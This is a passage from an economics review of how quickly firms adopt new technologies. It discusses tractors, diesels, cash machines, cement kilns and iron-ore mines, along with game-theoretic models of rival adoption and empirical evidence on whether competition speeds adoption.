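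In their model, farmers choose the cheapest mix of horses, tractors, labour and land each year. They have all the information they need, can rent any equipment they want and pay nothing to reorganise the farm. Given actual prices and wages, they still adopt tractors slowly, along much the same path as real farmers did. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model gives about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held constant, it gives far fewer than there actually were.

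The model's fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose the parameters to match the stocks of tractors and horses, relative to output, in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years tests the model, and horses disappear too quickly in it after 1940. The model can explain the delay in adopting tractors without assuming ignorance or lack of credit, but real farmers may well have suffered from both.

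Early tractors could also do fewer kinds of work than later ones. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, finds that tractors spread rapidly for the work they could first do, but reached other crops and tasks only when the technology became more general. A slow average rate of adoption can therefore hide fast adoption for the uses where a technology already works well.

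Competition pushes producers towards the cheapest method, and for many farmers in 1925 that was still farming with horses. Anyone arguing that competition will force firms to adopt a new technology quickly therefore needs separate evidence that it is already cheaper for most of them.

### Later cases in heavy industry

Industrial technologies that came after the tractor have often spread slowly too. Manuelli and Seshadri cite studies in which basic oxygen furnaces, which replaced an older way of making steel, took more than 20 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. High-pressure generating units in coal-fired power stations took more than 25 years. Across another group of 21 innovations, the average was 15 years.

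Cash machines are a better guide to how quickly firms adopt a technology they can add without scrapping long-lived equipment. Spanish savings banks had 169 of them in 1981 and 20,244 in 1998, an average increase of about a third a year. Some banks installed them throughout their branches within a few years, but others took well over a decade.

### From the first machine to full use

Firms often take years to expand their use of a technology after adopting it. Griliches notes that almost no Iowa farmers planted all their corn acreage with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, and new adopters began starting with larger shares only late in the spread of hybrids.

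Mansfield randomly selected 30 large railroads and measured how long diesels took to go from 10% to 90% of each railroad's locomotives. The average was nine years. Six railroads took three or four years, and three took fourteen or more.

These years come on top of the wait before a railroad started using diesels. A railroad that reached 10% a decade after the leader and then took the average time would reach 90% almost two decades after the leader reached 10%. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a 10–90 time of 25 years for diesels, while Mansfield found that the major railroads had all begun using them within about 15. The gradual switch within each railroad may explain the difference, if the longer figure counts locomotives rather than companies.

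Railroads that started late converted to diesel faster, presumably because they could see how diesels had performed elsewhere. Companies also converted faster when they expected a higher return or had more cash on hand, and large companies converted more slowly. Together these factors explain about 70% of the variation in speed. Mansfield found the opposite effect of size on the first purchase, which large firms tended to make earlier. Because large firms started early but finished slowly, the share of firms that have adopted a technology can be much higher than the share of work done with it, even when larger firms are given more weight.

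The savings banks show a similar pattern. Fuentelsaz, Gomez and Polo (2003), in *Intrafirm diffusion of new technologies*, estimated how many cash machines each bank could eventually use and measured how long it took to go from 10% to 90% of that number. The fastest bank took two years and the slowest more than seventeen. Of the 47 banks with usable estimates, 11 took five years or less, 24 took six to ten, and 12 took longer. Ten had not finished by 1998. As on the railroads, larger banks were slower and late starters were faster.

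These banks operated in the same country under the same regulator and could buy the same machine, but the slowest took at least eight times as long as the quickest. Competition may explain a little of the difference. In 1989 Spain lifted its last limits on where savings banks could open branches, which let them enter one another's territory. In Fuentelsaz and colleagues' year-by-year analysis, banks in less concentrated markets completed the change sooner, but that result is significant only at the 10% level, and market concentration has no significant effect in their simpler regression. Branch size had a more consistent effect, since a busy branch could spread the fixed cost of a machine over more customers.

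## Does a rival's adoption make it more worthwhile to adopt?

A rival's adoption does not necessarily make it more worthwhile to adopt. A firm usually earns less when a rival uses a new technology to cut costs. Whether the firm should buy the technology too depends on how much more it would earn with it than without it, and the rival's adoption can reduce its earnings in both cases. In the standard models of competition, each firm that adopts makes adoption less worthwhile for the next. Some real industries don't seem to fit these models. Banks in particular seem to have adopted sooner where their rivals already had.

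A firm that is losing customers to a rival doesn't necessarily gain by copying it. The claim that competition forces firms to adopt tends to confuse the harm from a rival's adoption with the gain from adopting in response. A small example shows why the two are different.

### Two firms and a cheaper process

Two firms make the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. A unit costs 40 to make, and a new process cuts this to 31. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, their yearly profits, before paying for the process, are:

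| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 400 | 400 |
| Only A adopts | 676 | 289 |
| Both adopt | 529 | 529 |

When A adopts, B loses 111, more than a quarter of its profit. If B then adopts, its profit rises from 289 to 529, a gain of 240. That is less than the 276 A gained by adopting first, so A's adoption has also made the process worth less to B.

This is because a lower unit cost is worth more to a firm that sells more units. Adopting raises either firm's sales by six units, but A goes from 20 to 26 while B, which has already lost sales to A, goes from 17 to 23.

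Suppose the process costs 260 a year to use. A adopts it, and its profit after paying for the process rises from 400 to 416. B would then make 269 if it adopted too and 289 if it didn't, so it does better to keep the old process, even if its managers know exactly why A's costs are lower and could copy A.

In this example, there is no price at which B adopts because A did. If the process costs 230 a year, both firms adopt and each keeps 299, so competition leaves both poorer. This looks like the forced adoption that the forecasts describe, but B would have adopted at that price even if A had not, because the process would have been worth 276 to it.

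With more firms, rivals' adoption does more harm to a firm that hasn't adopted and further reduces what it would gain by adopting. If the same market has five firms, each earning 100 at the start, the process is worth about 206 a year to the first firm that adopts it, 184 to the second, 161 to the third, 139 to the fourth and 116 to the fifth. Once the other four have adopted, the fifth firm's profit has fallen from 100 to 16. If the process costs 120 a year, the fifth firm would lose a little more by adopting. It may well close, in which case the technology spreads because adopters displace the firm rather than because it copies them.

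A rival's adoption lowers a firm's profit both with the technology and without it. The gain from adopting rises only if profit without the technology falls by more. In the two-firm example, profit with the technology falls by 147 and profit without it falls by 111, so the gain falls by 36.

### When customers buy from whoever is cheapest

Suppose instead that the two firms set prices rather than quantities, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. At the start, each firm undercuts the other until the price reaches 40 and neither makes any profit. If A adopts, it can charge just under 40, sell about 60 units and earn about 540 a year, while B loses every customer. If B adopts too, they undercut each other down to 31 and both earn nothing again. B would gain nothing by matching A, so it will not pay even a small amount for the process.

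Most markets lie between these two extremes. Petrakis (1994), in *Technology Diffusion in a Differentiated Industry*, gives formulas for products that are similar but not identical. A number $\gamma$ measures how close they are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With the same costs and the same cost reduction as before, the yearly gains from adopting are:

| $\gamma$ | Choosing quantities: first adopter | Choosing quantities: follower | Setting prices: first adopter | Setting prices: follower |
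|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 253 | 242 | 248 | 234 |
| 0.9 | 265 | 237 | 252 | 162 |
| 1 | 276 | 240 | 540 | 0 |

When firms compete on price, the follower gains less as the products become more alike. Petrakis proves that in this model the follower always adopts later under price competition than under quantity competition. So the kind of rivalry that punishes a laggard hardest can also give it the least reason to catch up. The extreme case does assume that A can serve the whole market at the same unit cost and that customers switch instantly, and few real firms could do the first or count on the second. (How the number of competitors affects adoption is a separate question.)

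### Identical firms, different dates

So far the price of the technology has stayed fixed. In practice it usually falls, and firms that don't adopt now can adopt later. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed that choice for two firms. Waiting costs a firm profit in the meantime but lets it adopt more cheaply. A firm's best date is when the two balance:

$$\text{gain from adopting} = r\,k(t) - k'(t)$$

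Here $k(t)$ is the price of the technology at time $t$ and $r$ is the interest rate. The right-hand side is what a firm saves by waiting a little longer, namely the interest on the purchase price plus the fall in that price.

In the two-firm example, suppose that the process now requires a machine that costs 5,000 today. Its price falls at 10% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The two firms are identical and know everything about the machine, and either could adopt first. One adopts in year 10, when the machine costs 1,840. The other gains less by adopting second, so it waits until the price reaches 1,600, about a year and five months later.

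In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, also from 1981, Reinganum showed that the same happens with any number of firms, even as the number approaches infinity. If the gain falls with each adoption, identical firms will adopt one after another. In the five-firm example, this spreads adoption over nearly six years. If the machine's price fell half as fast, adoption would be spread over more than eleven.

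Diffusion can therefore be slow even when firms are informed and competent. But these gaps are short compared with the decades that many technologies have taken to spread, so the effect is unlikely to be the main reason for those longer delays. Reinganum attributed the staggered dates purely to strategic behaviour. Petrakis, following an argument by Quirmbach, attributes them to the shrinking gain from adoption, and shows that a planner maximising welfare would also stagger adoption in this model.

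### The race to be first

In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates at the start and can't change them. The first adopter earns more profit than the second, so the second would like to swap places. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and react at once. If A plans to adopt in year 10, B can adopt just before, so A moves its own date earlier, and so on until going first is worth no more than going second.

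In the example, that happens around year 3, when the machine costs about 3,700. The race brings the first adoption forward by seven years. But the second firm still adopts in the middle of year 12, because its choice depends only on its own gain and the machine's price. The lag between the two firms therefore grows from less than a year and a half to more than eight years. The technology arrives sooner but spreads more slowly after its first use. The race is also so wasteful that both firms end up slightly poorer than if nobody had invented the machine.

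The race isn't the only possible outcome. Hoppe's (2002) survey of these models, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains that the race is the only equilibrium when a firm does better by leading at its best date than by any later adoption. That condition fails here because both firms would do better still by waiting and adopting together in about year 17 or 18. If each expects the other to wait, neither gains by adopting earlier, because the machine is too expensive before the middle of year 12 and the rival would copy at once after that. Quick copying, which is supposed to speed up adoption, can therefore delay it by removing the reward for going first.

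There is some evidence that firms race to enter before their rivals. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* examines drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. An early entrant can keep others out only in a mid-sized market, because in very small and very large markets everyone can predict how many cinemas will eventually open. Early entry followed that pattern, and the estimated model implies that strategic motives could raise the number of early entrants in mid-sized markets by as much as 50%. These motives didn't change the number of cinemas in the long run.

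Hoppe also reports Genesove's study of the adoption of offset printing presses by American daily newspapers from 1964 to 1967. A newspaper whose only rival had closed was less likely to adopt than one that still had a rival. This is consistent with rivals racing to adopt, although a market that has just lost a newspaper may be a poor place to invest for other reasons.

### When a rival's adoption does raise the gain

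The models above all concern a technology that lowers a firm's own costs and does nothing else. Several other features can reverse the result.

A rival's adoption most obviously makes a technology more worthwhile when there is a network effect, meaning that the technology is worth more to each user when others have it. An electronic payment system is of little use to a bank if no other bank can receive the payments. A rival's adoption then makes the technology more valuable to other firms, even though it also makes the rival stronger. But a firm that expects others to join may wait for them, as Hoppe notes, so network effects can delay the first adopters and speed up the later ones.

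Learning from others has a similar drawback. Suppose the process in the two-firm example costs 200 a year on a contract that firms can't cancel, and there is an even chance that it won't work for either firm. The first adopter can expect to gain at most half of 276, or 138, which is less than the 200 it would pay. But if the other firm had already shown that the process works, adopting it would be worth 240. So each firm waits for the other to go first, and neither adopts. In Hoppe's own model of this problem, firms race to adopt a technology when they are confident it will work and otherwise wait. In another model she describes, there is some chance that no firm ever adopts.

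A rival's purchase can also make adoption more worthwhile for everyone by lowering the technology's price, if suppliers charge less as they sell more. Purchases by firms in unrelated industries have the same effect, however, and firms that can see the price falling have a reason to wait.

Finally, customers may start to treat a feature as standard. A bank without a website loses little while no other bank has one, but may lose a lot once most do. Rivals' adoption then reduces profit without the technology by more than profit with it, so the gain from adopting rises.

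Theory, then, allows a rival's adoption to push either way. The answer has to come from data.

### Sorting the causes

Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, built a test around four reasons why firms adopt at different times.

- A *rank effect* arises because firms differ, for instance in size, and those with the most to gain adopt first.
- A *stock effect* arises because the gain from adopting depends on how many firms already use the technology. In Reinganum's model, more users mean a smaller gain.
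- An *order effect* arises because early adopters get something that later ones can't, such as the best sites or scarce skilled workers. A firm that waits loses its place in the queue, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's race.
- An *epidemic effect* arises because information about the technology spreads from users to non-users.

Rivals' adoption affects a firm's decision through two opposing effects. Gourlay and Pentecost (2000) point out in *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion* that a firm is less likely to adopt when there are already many users (the stock effect), but more likely to adopt when it expects more users soon, because it wants to get in before them (the order effect).

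Most tests estimate a firm's chance of adopting in a given year, if it hasn't already, and check whether that chance changes with the number of rivals that have adopted.

### Cash machines

Much of the evidence comes from studies of cash machines. Hannan and McDowell (1987) found that American banks were more likely to install them once their rivals had. Gourlay and Pentecost report that Hannan and McDowell measured rivals' adoption by the number of earlier adopters in the same state, and that the result is the opposite of the stock effect in Reinganum's model.

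Sharma's *Behind the Diffusion Curve* used different statistical methods and also found that the more banks in a market had cash machines, the more likely the remaining banks were to get them. Some states required banks to share their machines, which should have sped up adoption if the network was the main reason to adopt. The estimated effect of this requirement was slightly negative, which would fit with banks wanting machines that rivals' customers couldn't use, but it was not statistically significant. Sharma also warns that the methods in some earlier studies can lead to wrong conclusions about what drives adoption.

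Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that banks had some success in using ATMs to win customers from competitors. A rival's adoption could therefore hurt a bank, but the finding doesn't show that the bank could win those customers back by installing ATMs of its own.

Evidence from Spain suggests that banks may not have recovered all their losses by copying rivals that adopted first. *The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies* followed Spanish savings banks from 1988 to 2004 and separated the benefit of adopting cash machines early from the benefit of using many of them. Adopting early brought the larger benefit, which could persist even after late adopters were using the machines as much. Some of this benefit may have come from good management, since well-run banks may have been both more profitable and quicker to adopt.

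Gourlay and Pentecost studied 98 British banks and building societies from 1972 to 1997. They found that size, growth, profitability and learning affected when an institution adopted cash machines, but found little sign of a stock effect, even though rivals' adoption of the same technology had a clear effect in another country.

### Why firms may adopt together without responding to each other

Even a strong link between one firm's adoption and another's may have nothing to do with competition. If the price of cash machines falls, two rival banks in Ohio may both buy one within a year of each other, and a bank in Oregon that competes with neither may buy one too.

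A firm's decision to adopt can appear strongly linked to its rivals' adoption even when firms ignore one another, as they do in the model of falling costs that reproduces Mansfield's equation. With $b$ at 0.3, the chance that a firm without the machine adopts it rises from 3% a year when a tenth of firms have it to 15% when half do.

Including the machine's price in the analysis helps only if the researcher can also measure everything else that makes adoption easier over time. Better software, more experienced installers and customers' growing familiarity can all affect rivals at once. A count of earlier adopters across a whole state, such as Hannan and McDowell's, is likely to reflect some of these changes.

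A more convincing test compares firms that face the same costs on the same date but whose rivals have adopted to different extents. Another examines how firms respond when rivals adopt for reasons unconnected with the local market. *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, by Gowrisankaran and Stavins, applies the second test to electronic payments between banks, using adoption by small branches of large banks. A large bank is unlikely to have chosen its payment system to suit one small town, so if the town's other banks then adopt electronic payments, local conditions are a less plausible explanation.

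### Machine tools

Karshenas and Stoneman's test, on computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering, goes further than the early work on cash machines. It allows for the tools' price and its expected change, plant size and industry growth. They also criticise Hannan and McDowell for considering whether adoption pays now but not whether waiting would pay more.

In their 1990 working paper, the first recorded adoption was in 1968, and 267 of the 1,056 plants in the sample had adopted by 1980. Larger plants and plants in faster-growing industries adopted sooner. Plants held off when the price was about to fall further. After allowing for these factors, the chance of adopting still rose strongly with time, which Karshenas and Stoneman read as evidence of learning.

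Plants became more likely to adopt as the number of users grew, the opposite of what a stock effect would produce. The order effect had some support when Karshenas and Stoneman treated engineering as one industry, but when they split it into nine, the estimate had the wrong sign for 70% of plants. They conclude that rank and learning effects were strong and that there was little evidence for stock or order effects.

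This result counts against the models of rivalry, but it doesn't show that rivalry was absent. The number of users in an industry is the same for every plant in it and only goes up, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that improved over those twelve years. Even the nine narrower industries include many plants that never competed for the same customers. The positive effect of existing users could reflect learning, unmeasured costs or pressure from competitors.

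The survey also provides some evidence, though weak, that adopters displaced non-adopters. Of the plants that had not adopted by 1980, 29% had closed by 1986, compared with 19% of those that had adopted. But larger plants were more likely to adopt, and they may also have been more likely to survive whether or not they adopted.

### Online banking and hospital scanners

The best evidence that rivals' adoption can raise the gain from adopting comes from Hernández-Murillo, Llobet and Fuentes's *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption* (2006, revised 2010). They followed 4,103 American banks that did not yet offer online transactions in early 2003. For each bank, they measured the share of its rivals' local deposits held by rivals that already offered them.

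Where that share was above 80%, 62% of the banks had followed by the end of 2006, compared with 44% where it was below 20%. The group below 20% contains only 98 banks, but the pattern held across the full sample after the researchers allowed for each bank's size and finances, its customers' income and education, and the general trend over time. Banks in different towns could buy much the same software in any given quarter, so a nationwide fall in its cost can't easily explain why those with online rivals adopted sooner.

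Hernández-Murillo and colleagues argue that, as in the two-firm example, more online rivals reduce the profit from both going online and staying offline. They conclude that the profit from staying offline fell by more, and suggest that a bank without online services may have suffered a stigma. This supports the claim about competition, but online banking is a service that customers could see and ask for. If a rival processes its paperwork more cheaply, customers have no such reason to switch to it unless it also lowers its prices. The sample also consists mostly of small banks that were already late to adopt, so it offers little evidence about what pushed the early adopters.

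Carbó-Valverde and Rodríguez-Fernández (2009) likewise found that earlier adoption by rivals was among the main reasons cash machines and card terminals spread, along with network effects and market power. A rival's adoption may therefore encourage adoption more in banking than in most industries, since banks share payment networks and compete for customers who can compare their services.

Hospitals also compete for patients, and Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, studied when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. He modeled the purchases as a game of timing, in which each hospital considers when its rivals will buy, and estimated the profits and costs that would explain the actual dates. He then used the model to calculate how the dates would change if parts of the competition disappeared.

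Competition substantially changed when hospitals adopted scanners, mostly through business stealing, in which a hospital with a scanner takes patients from its neighbours. The race to get a scanner before a rival had a statistically significant effect but accounted for only a small share of the change. This split depends on the model fairly describing how hospitals decide, which it may not, since many hospitals have aims other than profit.

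## Do more competitive markets adopt new technology sooner?

More competitive markets do not reliably adopt new technology sooner. Foreign competition has made sheltered industries far more efficient, and it probably led some European manufacturers to use more computers. But American banks and cement plants adopted expensive new equipment sooner where they had fewer competitors. How a firm responds when a particular rival adopts is a separate question, because a firm can face fierce competition from rivals that all use the old technology.

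### What a monopolist stands to gain

Economists have long disagreed about this. Schumpeter argued that large firms in concentrated markets invest more in innovation. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from a better process, because the new profits partly replace profits it already earns.

The earlier example, in which a new process cuts unit cost from 40 to 31, can show why both arguments work. If a monopolist adopts the process, its yearly profit rises from 900 to 1,190, a gain of 290. If instead many firms sell at cost and earn nothing, and only one gets the process, that firm takes the whole market and earns about 540, like the lone adopter under price competition. The monopolist gains less because it was already earning 900.

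Arrow's result holds only if the adopter has exclusive use of the process, as an inventor with a patent might. A firm that buys a machine usually can't stop its competitors from buying one too. If every firm can use the process, it is worth 290 a year to the monopolist, 276 to the first adopter in a market of two firms and 206 to the first in a market of five. At a cost of 250 a year for each firm, the monopolist adopts, one of the two firms adopts, and none of the five does, because each sells too little for the savings to cover the fixed cost. Schumpeter's argument is therefore often more relevant for technologies that firms buy rather than invent.

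In 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined the two views in a model where the relationship between competition and innovation is an inverted U. Some competition encourages firms to innovate to get ahead of close rivals, but beyond a certain point it leaves too little profit to reward the effort. The idea is plausible, but almost any result fits it unless someone can say in advance where the peak is.

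### Iron ore

For nearly a century, the iron-ore mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competitors in supplying the region's steelmakers. Ore could sell for as little as $10 a ton at the mine, so shipping costs protected the mines from imports. Then steel production slumped on both sides of the Atlantic in the early 1980s, and the price of Brazilian ore in Europe fell sharply. In Chicago, Brazilian ore pellets would have cost over 20% more than local ones in the late 1970s, but over 20% less a few years later.

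Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that output per hour in the American and Canadian iron ore industries doubled within a few years, after changing little in the previous decade. Mines in Australia and Brazil, which faced much less pressure, improved little over the same period. The gains came overwhelmingly from mines that stayed open. In Minnesota, closures never accounted for more than 7% of the improvement since 1980.

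This is some of the best evidence that competition makes firms more efficient, but new technology contributed very little to the gains. The mines made only minor technical improvements, and investment fell to record lows relative to output.

The large change was in how people worked. Before the crisis, machine operators weren't allowed to do even simple repairs on their own machines. Repair workers belonged to almost 30 job categories, and each could work only in their own category, so machines stood idle until the right person arrived. Once the mines faced permanent closure, workers and managers relaxed these rules. At Minnesota's largest mine, repair staff fell from about half of the workforce to a quarter.

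Schmitz also compares the mines with the American steel industry, where technology advanced much faster in the 1980s. Yet labour productivity rose by 63% in steel and by 103% in iron ore. He points out that nobody doubted the steel industry would survive in some form, whereas the iron-ore industry might not have.

A threat to an industry's survival can therefore raise productivity while discouraging adoption, since few owners will buy new equipment for a mine that may soon close. The threat could still help adoption later, because new machines often require new work rules and may be easier to use in a mine that has already relaxed its rules.

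Thomas Holmes and Schmitz reviewed many such episodes in 2010, and nearly all the studies they covered found that productivity rose when competition increased. But most of these studies measured productivity, which can double with hardly any new technology, as it did in the mines.

### Computers, patents and Chinese imports

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) offers a better test because it measures the technology itself. It studied manufacturers in twelve European countries as imports from China surged. One measure was computers per worker at almost 23,000 plants between 2000 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by ten percentage points over five years, computers per worker rose by about 3.6% more than they otherwise would have.

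Technology may also affect imports, since Chinese exporters may find it harder to sell in industries where European firms are improving quickly. To avoid this problem, Bloom and colleagues used the end of Europe's quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, which followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas had covered all women's dresses but only 5% of men's trousers, a pattern that reflected the bargaining power of different industries in the 1950s and 1960s. When the quotas ended, Chinese imports of the affected products rose by 240% on average. Plants in the industries that lost the most protection increased their computers per worker faster, and the estimated effect of Chinese imports was larger than in the simpler comparison.

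However, computers per worker can rise because a plant buys computers or because it loses workers. In the full sample, the same ten-point rise in China's share was associated with a fall of about 2% in employment, so the total number of computers rose by only about 1.6%. Bloom and colleagues report that their main results hold when they allow for changes in employment. But in the quota test, doing so cuts the estimate for computers by more than half and leaves it borderline statistically significant.

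Even at face value, the effect is modest. Bloom and colleagues estimate that competition from Chinese imports accounted for 13.5% of the rise in computers per worker between 2000 and 2007. Most of that came from increases within surviving plants, rather than from plants with few computers shrinking or closing. The estimate rises to 32% with offshoring included, but offshoring, in which firms moved their less computerised work to China, is a different process from competition. So most of the spread of computers in these industries had other causes, even during one of the largest increases in competition that European manufacturers had ever faced.

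Imports from other rich countries also compete with European products, but they had little or no effect on technology. Competition in general may therefore matter less than competition that makes an old product unprofitable. In a related model, Bloom and colleagues suggest that cheap Chinese goods freed workers and equipment from making old products, which made it cheaper to develop new ones.

Their finding that firms facing more Chinese competition took out more patents received more attention but is much weaker. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, traced it largely to a decision to add one to every firm's number of patents before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. Among textile and clothing firms, average patents fell by 94% both in the group most exposed to China (from 0.72 to 0.042) and in the other group (from 1.97 to 0.11), mainly because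 many recent applications were still pending when the data were collected. After adding one, the declines become 39% for the exposed group and 63% for the other, so the exposed firms appear to have done much better.

Campbell and Mau also found coding errors in a check that should have avoided this problem. Once they corrected the errors, Chinese competition had either no significant effect on patents or a negative one. In *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (2021), Bloom and colleagues answered that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results.

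The result for computers is also in some doubt. Campbell and Mau wrote in their March 2020 draft that it would disappear if the main analysis allowed for differences between narrowly defined industries, but they left this claim out of their June version. Bloom and colleagues had reported that the result survives this change. But their estimate and margin of error for narrow industries match those for broader ones to three decimal places, so one of the two sets of figures may be a mistake.

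American firms seem to have responded to Chinese competition by inventing less. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) matched three decades of American patents to the companies that owned them. Patenting fell in sectors that faced more import competition, as did sales, profits and research spending. The fall was larger among firms that were already less profitable. In the earlier working paper, Autor and colleagues concluded that firms responded mainly by scaling back their global operations.

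An inverted U could reconcile the European and American results if American firms faced so much competition that they were past the peak. Campbell and Mau doubt this because Chinese imports reached fairly similar levels in both places. Patents also measure invention rather than adoption, and a company can cut its research while buying more machines from other companies. A Canadian study that Campbell and Mau cite comes closer to measuring adoption, and it found that Chinese competition reduced improvements to firms' production processes.

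Outside rich countries, the evidence is more favourable to competition. Shu and Steinwender (2018) reviewed the research in *The Impact of Trade Liberalization on Firm Productivity and Innovation* and concluded that freer trade appears to raise both productivity and innovation in emerging economies. But freer trade also gives firms better imported parts and larger export markets, so not all of these gains are due to competition.

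### Cash machines and cement kilns

Banks and cement plants compete mostly with others nearby, so researchers can compare firms in the same industry that face very different amounts of competition. In *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984), American banks in more concentrated local markets were more likely to adopt cash machines in a given year, other things being equal. Larger banks were also more likely to adopt them.

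The two findings are related but not the same, since a large bank can still face many competitors. The evidence on firm size is fairly consistent. Studies of banks, coal-fired power stations, machine tools and hospital scanners all found that larger organisations adopted sooner, although a well-known study of the basic oxygen furnace in steel did not. The evidence on concentration is more divided, even for cash machines. Among the Spanish savings banks described earlier, those in less concentrated markets may have finished installing their machines sooner, but the effect was weak.

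Cement provides a longer record of adoption. The precalciner kiln heats the raw material before it enters the main kiln, which reduces fuel use by 25 to 35%, according to Armitage, Miller and colleagues (2023). An American plant installed the first one in 1974, and by 2013 these kilns made up 74% of the industry's capacity. Cement is expensive to move, so a plant competes mainly with other plants nearby.

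Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, followed hundreds of older kilns that their owners could have replaced with a newer type. Plants were more likely to adopt the new kiln when fuel was expensive and there was more construction nearby, and less likely when they had many competitors. A 10% increase in competition reduced the chance of adoption by roughly 15 to 22%. A plant with no nearby competitors was almost five times as likely as the average plant to respond to higher fuel costs by installing the new kiln. Macher and colleagues also found, in the version they published in 2021, that plants adopted more readily where they had few competitors nearby.

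Places with many cement plants may differ from places with few in ways that also affect adoption. Strong demand, for instance, could both attract competitors and make a new kiln more profitable. Macher and colleagues therefore predicted each plant's current competition from the number of competitors twenty years earlier. This is reasonable for kilns that last for decades, but it fails if the local conditions that attracted those competitors lasted equally long.

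Their explanation is the same as in the example with five firms. A new kiln has a large fixed cost, and a plant that shares its customers with many others can't spread that cost over enough cement. In their model, competition can start a race to adopt first and still reduce the number of firms that ever adopt, but the actual plants showed little sign of such a race.

Macher and colleagues limit this explanation to technologies that any firm can buy, that cost a small buyer as much as a large one, and that don't let an adopter drive out all its competitors. A small firm that can rent a technology in small amounts avoids much of the problem, although it may still have to pay a fixed cost to reorganise.

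Competition also made plants more likely to shut their old kilns. The technology's share of capacity can therefore rise in a crowded market even if few plants there adopt it. This shift may reduce future competition. Miller, Osborne and colleagues (2023) found in *Technology and Market Power* that concentration and profit margins in American cement rose between 1974 and 2019, which they attribute to the new kilns. Prices did not rise, presumably because the new kilns made cement cheaper to produce.

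### Sales lost during the changeover

Adopting a technology can cost a firm more than the price of the equipment, because the firm may lose sales while it installs the new system and learns to use it. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2008) argues that these losses deter competitive firms less, because their profit margins are lower and they give up less on each missed sale.

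Suppose that adopting the process in the earlier example makes a firm lose a quarter of one year's sales, and that its only cost is the profit it would have made on them at its old margin. The table shows how long the first adopter would take to recover that profit.

| Firms in the market | Yearly profit per firm before adopting | Profit lost in the changeover | Yearly gain afterwards | Time to recover the loss |
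|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 225 | 290 | 9 months |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 276 | 4 months |
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 206 | 6 weeks |

The monopolist still gains the most each year, but it has the weakest reason to accept the disruption now, because it would lose profit on the sales it interrupts. A firm that makes no profit on its current sales doesn't face that loss. If the monopolist's managers expect to leave within a year, or doubt that the new process will work, they may well keep the old one.

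The argument depends on sales during the changeover being lost rather than delayed, and on customers returning afterwards. A monopolist's customers may have nowhere else to go and just wait, in which case the monopolist loses very little. A competitive firm's customers can go to a rival during the changeover and stay there. Competition could therefore make switching technology riskier for a business that depends on long customer relationships, such as a bank.

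The argument does fit the iron-ore mines. Changing a mine's work rules risks a strike, which costs the most when profits are high. By the time Minnesota's workers and managers relaxed the rules, the owners had mothballed a quarter of the mines and temporarily closed the rest, so there was little production left for a strike to disrupt.

But high profits don't always prevent such changes. New owners at Robe River, an Australian mine that faced no crisis, abruptly ended similar rules in 1986. Resistance shut the mine for short periods, but output per hour then tripled. Schmitz suggests that profitable mines may also have kept wasteful rules for so long because workers and managers disagreed about how to share the gains, or feared that the other side would break its promises.

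Lost sales and fixed costs may together explain some of the conflicting evidence. Firms with few competitors can more easily afford a technology when its main cost is a large piece of equipment, such as a cement kiln, while firms with thin margins have less to lose when the main cost is sales lost to disruption. This explanation is tentative because no study here measured both costs in the same industry.

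### Sectors with little competition

Much of a modern economy faces weak competition or none. In the United States, government, including public schools and hospitals, accounts for roughly 11% of GDP. Private health and social care add about 8%, and private education and utilities add between 1% and 2% each. Together these sectors produce a little over a fifth of GDP and employ nearly a third of payroll workers.

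Hospitals aren't entirely sheltered from competition, since it affected when they bought MRI scanners. But patients can choose a hospital for its scanner much more easily than for its efficient billing or its choice of drugs, especially in an emergency. An electricity company with a local monopoly may have to pass its savings on to customers when the regulator next sets prices, which weakens its reason to cut costs.

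A good technology can spread unevenly when competition is weak, as happened with beta blockers, cheap drugs that reduce deaths after a heart attack. In a 2005 study, Jonathan Skinner and Douglas Staiger compared how readily American states adopted these drugs and, decades earlier, hybrid corn and tractors. States that had been slow to adopt corn tended to be slow with beta blockers too. Adoption was linked to schooling and the strength of social ties, but not to average income. Because doctors and farmers work under very different economic pressures, this gives some support to the sociologists Griliches had disputed.

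Sheltered sectors such as schools, hospitals and government offices are too small to disprove the claim about competition on their own. If they never used a technology and every other industry adopted it completely, the industries using it would still produce nearly four-fifths of American output, easily a majority. But the rest of the economy isn't uniformly competitive either. Many banks and cement plants, though private, have only a few competitors close enough to take their customers.

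## How quickly do adopters displace firms that do not adopt?

In the best-documented cases, adopters took 10 to 40 years to displace firms that did not adopt. Minimills, a cheaper kind of steelworks, took about 25 years to win most of the American market for steel bars and about 40 to win half of the whole steel market. Crampton suggested that new firms could replace slow adopters in this way, but a firm can survive for years with an outdated process, even under perfect competition.

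### When an old plant closes

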